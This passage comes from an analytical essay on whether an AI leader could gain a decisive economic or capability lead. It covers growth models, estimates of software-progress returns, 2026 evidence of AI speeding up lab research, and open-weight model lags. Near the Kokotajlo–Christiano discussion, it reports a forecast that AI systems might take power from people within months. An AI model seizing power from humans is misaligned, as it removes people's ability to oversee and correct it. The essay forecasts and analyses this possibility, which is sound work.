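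| Policy from a fivefold gap onwards | Hundredfold gap averted, self-improvement present | Averted, self-improvement absent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several parts of the loop at once, though this result is based on only about 80 runs. Against self-improvement it mostly causes delay, and even the strong form postpones the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years.

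The policy does poorly against self-improvement largely because its effect is small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50, and only about one in eight of the positive values Sytsma could draw lies below 0.06. In the other cases, self-improvement still outpaces imitation after the intervention. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would look far more effective, but the simulations provide no evidence on whether any real policy could do that.

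Sytsma's most general finding is that weak action taken early tends to beat strong action taken late. In a simplified example, the logarithm of the income ratio grows by 20% a year. The leader then needs about four years to go from twice to five times the challenger's income, and another five to reach a hundred times. Halving the growth rate to 10% at the twofold stage means the hundredfold gap arrives 19 years after that stage instead of nine and a half. Waiting until the fivefold stage and cutting the rate to 8% means it arrives after 17 years, because the stronger policy has less time to work.

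A strong enough policy, however, can start later and still work. Because the equations are linear, the strength needed to turn divergence into convergence is the same at a twofold gap as at a fiftyfold one. A policy that is too weak only postpones the outcome. The simulations fit this. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well at all the early starting points, while weak and medium denial became less effective with delay. With self-improvement, strong denial that began early prevented the hundredfold gap in about 25% of runs, and this share fell quickly as the gap grew.

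A real challenger may also lack the means to carry out denial. The United States and its allies use the chip export controls mentioned in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* against countries behind them. To do the same to a leader, a challenger would have to control something the leader can't replace.

### Does catching up get easier or harder with distance?

Sytsma assumes that the pull of imitation is proportional to the gap on the logarithmic scale. In a footnote, Sytsma acknowledges that if the pull grew faster than that, the economies would converge towards "a very large, but finite, gap" instead of diverging forever. Suppose the logarithmic gap grows by 20% a year at first, but this rate drops by five percentage points for every unit of the gap. The gap would level off at 4 units, and the leader would stay 55 times ahead.

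The opposite is also possible. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two ways a country might catch up with the technological leader. In the first, the pull grows in proportion to the leader's lead. In the second, the pull has a ceiling, because a country that is very far behind struggles to use the most advanced technology. Sytsma's assumption lies between the two. The table shows the strength of the pull under each, before multiplying by a country's own rate of catch-up.

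| Leader's technology relative to the challenger's | Pull without a ceiling | Sytsma's model | Pull with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

All three are nearly the same close to parity, so they are hard to tell apart using data from close races, but they differ enormously when the gap is large. If the leader's own research gives it an advantage of two percentage points of growth a year and the rate of catch-up is 1%, then without a ceiling on catch-up the leader ends up three times ahead. With a ceiling, the challenger can recover at most one point a year, and the gap grows forever.

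Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the one with a ceiling fitted the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to avoid falling further behind the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

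Sytsma's model has no minimum starting capability that a challenger needs to catch up, but a ceiling on imitation would create one. Suppose feedback widens the logarithmic gap by 5% a year, while imitation near parity shrinks it by 15%. In the linear model, every challenger catches up. With a ceiling on imitation, a challenger less than about 17-fold behind still catches up, but one beyond that threshold falls further behind indefinitely. A temporary head start could then have permanent effects if it put the leader more than about 17-fold ahead.

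It is unclear which version would fit AI. Sytsma suggests imitation might speed up when the gap is large, since there is more to gain from it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) derives two conditions under which AI developers catch up with one another: returns to investment must diminish, and developers must direct their improvements at the areas where they are behind. Sytsma's linear equations do not include diminishing returns.

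But a reader's reply below *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes how imitation might weaken just when the leader pulls away. Once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows the important secrets, so nobody can leak them or take them to a rival. The twentieth century, when people did the research and carried it abroad, may be a poor guide to that situation.

### Human bottlenecks, allies and trade

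The hundredfold gap also depends on the assumption that AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma's model adds AI workers to human ones, with each AI worker between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person. The upper figure is based on AI working about four times as many hours a week as a person and being four times as efficient.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of automation in the US economy to similarly argue that such bottlenecks would restrain explosive growth.

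If AI does 90% of a chain of tasks instantly and people take as long as before on the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. A hundredfold rise requires AI to do 99%. In an appendix, Sytsma replaces perfect substitution with a more flexible assumption and finds that divergence remains possible. But extra deployment adds less to income while people still do much of the work, so bottlenecks would probably delay a decisive economic advantage even if they didn't prevent it.

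The model also has only two blocs, so a third country cannot join the weaker side. Because Sytsma compares income per person, the size of a bloc does not affect the result. In Davidson's analysis, by contrast, a country or bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States above half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

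Even a country of that size would depend on others, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would therefore probably keep trading, and trade spreads technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI systems might guide German workers in German factories building new kinds of robots. American companies would then earn income from the AI, while German companies would gain the factories and the practice. Sytsma's equations assign both the income and the learning to whichever bloc deploys the AI, so they can't represent a leader that earns income by helping its challengers learn.

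## A laboratory whose AI does its research

In Langley's model, the race explodes only above a threshold, and self-improvement feedback was present in nearly all of Sytsma's runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Both modellers had to assume how strong this feedback is. An AI laboratory is the best place to look for evidence of its real strength, because better AI can speed up work on the next model there without first transforming an economy. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, while an outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as before.

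### Doublings of software per doubling of effort

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a laboratory whose AI does all the research while its stock of computers stays the same. Progress must then come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If that progress keeps getting faster, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

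Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and doublings keep getting faster. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, the pace stays the same.

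The variable *r* expresses this more generally as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field, doubles once. When *r* is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, so growth is faster than exponential. When *r* is below 1, the difficulty grows faster.

This measure translates directly into Langley's growth equation. Let A be the level of software and R the cumulative effort, so that A = R^r. Because AI does the research, effort accumulates in proportion to A. In suitable units:

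dR/dt = A

dA/dt = r·R^(r−1)·A = r·A^(2−1/r)

Langley's equation has the exponent 1−β where this one has 2−1/r, so β = 1/r − 1. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is about 11% less time at *r* = 1.2 (β of about −0.17) and about 19% more at *r* = 0.8 (β of 0.25). Langley's value of −0.3 for β corresponds to an *r* of about 1.4.

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal to a challenger. Suppose the leader's first doubling after it automates its research takes one month, the pace Eth and Davidson use as an illustration. Suppose also that a challenger automates its research three months later, starts from the same level, and follows the same path.

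| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Capability ratio after 3 months | Capability ratio after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 | 4 |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 11 | 26 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 15 | about 630 |

The challenger is three months behind in every row. At *r* = 0.8 it starts to catch up as soon as it has automated its own research, even if nobody shares anything with it. At *r* = 1.4 the equation reaches infinity after about five and a half months, so the last figure mostly reflects how close the model is to breaking down.

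### Is *r* above 1?

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson, for example, use a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems across many kinds of algorithm. American employment and degrees in computing have grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of around 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

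Epoch AI did the calculation more carefully for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these because it relies on the same deep learning methods as today's leading models. Its estimated *r* ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The estimate measures research effort by counting the people who published papers. If the average newcomer contributed less than the pioneers did, effort grew more slowly than the count did, and the true *r* is higher.

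Eth and Davidson then adjust *r* upwards. They think it could double because better tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and double again because measures of efficiency miss some improvements in what AI can do. Their best guess is an *r* of roughly 1 to 4, and most of the gap between 1.4 and 4 comes from adjustments that nobody has measured well. The newer estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggest that software progress does not accelerate without help from other feedback loops, which would put *r* at the lower end of that range or below it.

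*r* must eventually fall to zero, whatever its value now, because there is a limit to how intelligent a fixed set of computers can become. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If people can learn their jobs with a hundredth of the computation, AI should have a lot of room to become more efficient.

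### The case that experiments are the bottleneck

A more serious objection is that all these estimates come from years in which computing power was growing fast. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may be due to hardware. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no additional computers could have more ideas than it can test.

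How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers, with experiments held constant, multiplies useful research output by 2^a, where *a* is less than 1. Growth then accelerates only if *r* times *a* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.4, the image recognition estimate, *a* has to be above 0.71. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that *a* is 0.5, growth slows even when *r* is 1.9.

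Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If each doubling of software halves the computing power needed for a useful experiment, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same machines, and the condition returns to *r* > 1. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and turn to methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompting.

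The reply is weakest if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that a laboratory working on "GPT-12" might learn little from tests on a system the size of GPT-3. Cheaper computation would then allow bigger experiments rather than more experiments. Training time is a similar difficulty, since a new generation of models can take months to train. Here too they expect efficiency gains to help, by shortening the time between generations. Ord showed that an explosion requires this time to shrink.

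A compute bottleneck would slow the leader's acceleration, but it would not necessarily help challengers. If computing power for experiments limits progress, a challenger with a third of the leader's computers can't make up the shortfall with clever AI researchers, even if it obtains a copy of the leader's model. The gap might then widen slowly and be very hard to close.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

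The argument for a decisive lead is that even an ordinary lead can be enough if AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in much less time than the lead. Bostrom reasoned that if this transition takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it together, because rivals are usually further apart than that. Davidson's guess that a six-month lag could come to mean a millionfold gap in effective compute follows the same logic.

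*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) tried to extend this to slower transitions by analogy with history. During the industrial era, a country about 30 years ahead of its rivals in technology could have dominated them. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of ordinary progress would take between about 4 months and 3 years. Projects often lead by that much, and the leader could preserve its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo added that the argument would fail if leaks also sped up tenfold.

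Kokotajlo later found a flaw that doesn't depend on leaks. Suppose a project's secret discoveries put it a year ahead of everyone else, and AI then makes research ten times faster everywhere. The project's lead shrinks to about five weeks, because that is how long the others now need to rediscover its secrets. To stay a year ahead, it would need ten times as many secrets. A project that produces only a small part of the world's progress can't easily accumulate that many, because it gets most of its new ideas from outside, at the same time as everyone else.

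The correction nearly reversed Kokotajlo's conclusion for a world in which many projects contribute to progress. It matters less if one laboratory does most of the important research, or if one laboratory's research speeds up before anyone else's. The other projects then take almost as long as before to rediscover that laboratory's secrets, while it adds new ones much faster.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, expects competing projects to stay close together. He thinks intelligence comes from a great many separate improvements, and that no small team is likely to find enough of them alone to outgrow the rest of the world. A project that hides its discoveries also gives up what it could have earned or learned by trading them, while its rivals trade and benefit from one another's work.

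Paul Christiano, whose criticism Kokotajlo was answering when the flaw came to light, had a different argument for gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds AI that could transform the world, many people will have slightly weaker AI, which will already have made the world richer and research faster. The first project to reach the next level would therefore face strong competitors. Christiano has since come to expect much faster progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in November 2026 that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast leaves rivals less time to respond, but it is about AI taking power from people, which could happen even if several laboratories were tied for the lead.

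### What laboratories observed in 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

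In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI that does so alone. Such help could be a major factor even if progress has not sped up, because if research is getting harder, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Even so, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

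The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic is more detailed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

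The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

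METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

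Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. The redactions make the estimate harder to trust and are also a real example of the secrecy that Kokotajlo's leader relies on.

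Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models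 from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A laboratory can cross Anthropic's threshold, which concerns how fast progress is, without crossing Langley's, which concerns whether each doubling makes the next one come sooner. A laboratory that gains a large AI workforce will speed up even if *r* is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, although every doubling takes 35% longer than the last. A year at double speed is therefore consistent with the start of either an explosion or a fizzle. Cotra points out that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to check whether the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the work.

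### Code, surveys and discoveries

Less direct measures of AI's contribution can be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If progress has only doubled, most of the extra code does little to speed it up, or something else is limiting research. Employees' own estimates are no more reliable. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

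A test by Epoch AI shows how far AI was from making discoveries alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the same models might do better with guidance from researchers. The result fits METR's picture of AI that speeds up human researchers considerably but can't yet replace them in the work that matters most.

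Owen and Bye note that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are building automated AI researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Tests will have to improve to track how close the two companies are.

If Anthropic has sped up and others haven't, the gap between them should be growing quickly. Suppose a rival was level with Anthropic in October 2025 and kept to the old pace. After a year, Anthropic would lead by almost 11 months of progress at the old pace if it moved 1.9 times as fast, and by about 5 months if it moved 1.4 times as fast. Google's finding suggests that laboratories can differ this much, but Google and Anthropic measured themselves on different indices, and Google may have started from a faster pace. All of these laboratories have capable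 AI, so a challenger among them starts far closer to the leader than Langley's newcomers do. Nothing in the 2026 evidence indicates that catching up had become impractical for them.

### The lead that outsiders can't see

Laboratories use models internally before they release them, so the best public model may be well behind the best one in use. In METR's data, adding unreleased models to Anthropic's public ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models makes it hard to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that there was a single jump when Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

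OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model, according to GPT-4's system card. If capability doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2.2 during a delay that long, and if it doubles every three months, by a factor of 5. A laboratory that speeds up its research therefore also hides more of its lead, unless it releases its models sooner. Competition can push it to do so, and The News International links Google DeepMind's use of AI in research to a faster launch schedule.

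If two laboratories both hold back their models for three months, their public models are as far apart in time as their private ones. If the leader waits longer than the challenger, comparing public models understates the leader's advantage. This is likely if the challenger needs publicity or customers more urgently. The comparison can also identify the wrong leader, if a laboratory that appears to be behind has an unreleased model that is ahead.

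Laboratories can also run a model with far more computing power than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates the difference at a factor of 10,000, so even a challenger with access to the same model might get much less research out of it. And a challenger can't train on a model's outputs while the model remains private, so distillation can only begin after the leader has had months to use the model to develop its successor.

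## Open-weight developers following the closed frontier

The gap between closed laboratories and open-weight developers is the best-measured one in AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model the day it is released and run the same tests on it as on its closed rivals. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Since 2024, leading open-weight models have usually been two to six months behind the closed frontier on public benchmarks, and further behind on tests their developers couldn't see in advance.

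### Counting back from a release date

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses yaroslavvb's method, which counts back from a model's release to the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. But Raschka takes the scores from an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model that got there first | Days behind |
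|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 |

Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows, and the release dates point to the other three.

These figures are low points, because after a release the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If open-weight developers released one model every six months, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about five months.

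Looking back also gives a shorter lag than looking forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains the distinction. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, more than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, but no more than Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September. Looking back from Kimi's release to Fable 5.1's, the lag is 64 days. Looking forward from Fable 5's release, up to 148 days passed before an open-weight model beat it. People usually care about the forward lag, but it can only be forecast for today's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 368 on 3 December.

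### Why the same model can be two months behind or eight

According to its developer's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models from two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind. Part of its comparison with GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the evaluation, shows where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
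|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics contest is nearly saturated, so it can't distinguish GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek's model. The large differences are on tests that DeepSeek did not feature in its report, two of which use private questions. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high.

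Open-weight models from developers other than DeepSeek also trail the closed frontier. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers tune their models to well-known tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But the private figure may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can make an open-weight model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

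The measured gap also depends on how "matching" is defined. Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 counts an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average rises to six months. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* that Mozilla got 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's four-month average.

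Open-weight models do worst on long tasks they must complete alone. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

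Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task in 61% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so in only 8%. The two systems would score nearly the same on a short test.

### Whether the lag has changed since 2024

The lag on public benchmarks has stayed roughly the same. Raschka's five figures show no clear trend, and Epoch AI's average rose only from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four (early 2026). The private benchmarks suggest that the lag has grown. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has widened since.

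The evidence on cyber capabilities is mixed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But that result comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was longer on simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

The most optimistic account comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. At the start of each era, a closed laboratory jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. They find that open-weight models catch up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. However, three eras provide only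 two halvings, and an era's first closed model is no longer the frontier by the time others match it.

Extrapolating such trends is risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line from one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Doubleword had cautioned that a single benchmark is only a partial measure.

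If the leaders have sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, the capability ratio between them and a challenger grows even when the lag in months stays constant. A four-month lag means a ratio of 1.6 if capability doubles every six months, but 2.5 if it doubles every three. Epoch AI's index doesn't show such an increase. The average gap was about 7 points in the earlier period and 8 in early 2026, a difference within the margin of error, but that measurement ended in May.

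### What followers learn from the leader

Open-weight developers start from public knowledge, including the knowledge that a result is possible. A post on the blog sriramk compares this to the four-minute mile, which nobody had run until Roger Bannister did in 1954, and which five more runners managed in the next two years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples from AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also followed o1 with reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

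Leading laboratories publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Ideas still leak from closed laboratories, but those laboratories can also read everything open-weight developers publish, so Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas does much to offset a large difference in compute.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. At that pace, a follower that fully understood a new closed model on its release day would still finish its own three months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro came less than three months after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot probably had much of what it needed before Fable 5.1 was released.

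Distillation gives followers training data from the leader's model as well as ideas. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's outputs. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. DeepSeek-R1's abilities can be passed on with relatively little data, about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text). Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

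A distilled model is usually worse than the model it was distilled from, and it retains some skills better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scores 97% on a mathematics benchmark and 72% on graduate-level science questions, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores 93% and 49%. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, but not ten times less.

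Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it played at most a small part, and that Moonshot succeeded by applying known methods well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi is weak at hacking. Moonshot could have distilled from public versions of American models, whose safeguards limit what they reveal about attacks. But Kimi could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot spent little effort on it, so the test results can't show whether distillation was the cause.

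### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the resulting "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from the "performance effect", in which a given budget buys better performance. Someone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could get performance that would have cost about $200,000 four years earlier.

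Suppose a capability requires a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has advanced further, so capabilities spread without the leader losing its lead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, where everyone else catches up. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress is worth little.

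Pilz and colleagues start by assuming constant budgets and equal access to better methods. But leaders have widened the gap by raising their spending much faster than others and keeping many of their discoveries secret. Releasing a model's weights narrows it by letting people use a system they could not have afforded to train.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will nevertheless approach the leader, because extra compute yields less and less. They use a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

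L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Ten times more compute brings a model only 30% closer to the floor. Better chips and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 3.9 each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training throughout.

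The table applies their formula to two developers that each start with $1,000. The last column shows how long ago the leader reached the small developer's current loss.

| Years since the start | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

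The small developer's gap in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the time lag and the ratio of compute never stop growing. If the starting point is GPT-2's training budget in 2019, the peak falls in the early to middle 2020s. With an older version of the formula, the peak comes after about ten years.

A tiny difference in loss may still matter a lot. The formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning or from AI-generated data. They also show that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row. In contests between AI systems, a slight edge can decide who wins, so a hacker may still lose to a defender whose model is only slightly better at predicting text.

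Their evidence from real models is limited. Models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use have moved much closer to the best ones. The data on training budgets are inconclusive but tentatively suggest a constant or growing gap.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much imitation helps. If a follower used the same algorithms as the leader but always had a tenth of its compute, it would be about ten and a half months behind. A lag of four months corresponds to having about 40% of the leader's effective compute. Open-weight developers with a tenth of the leader's compute and a four-month lag would therefore be making up a factor of about four in effective compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's guess about distillation. If they are eight months behind, the factor is less than two.

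### Restrictions on chips and on access to models

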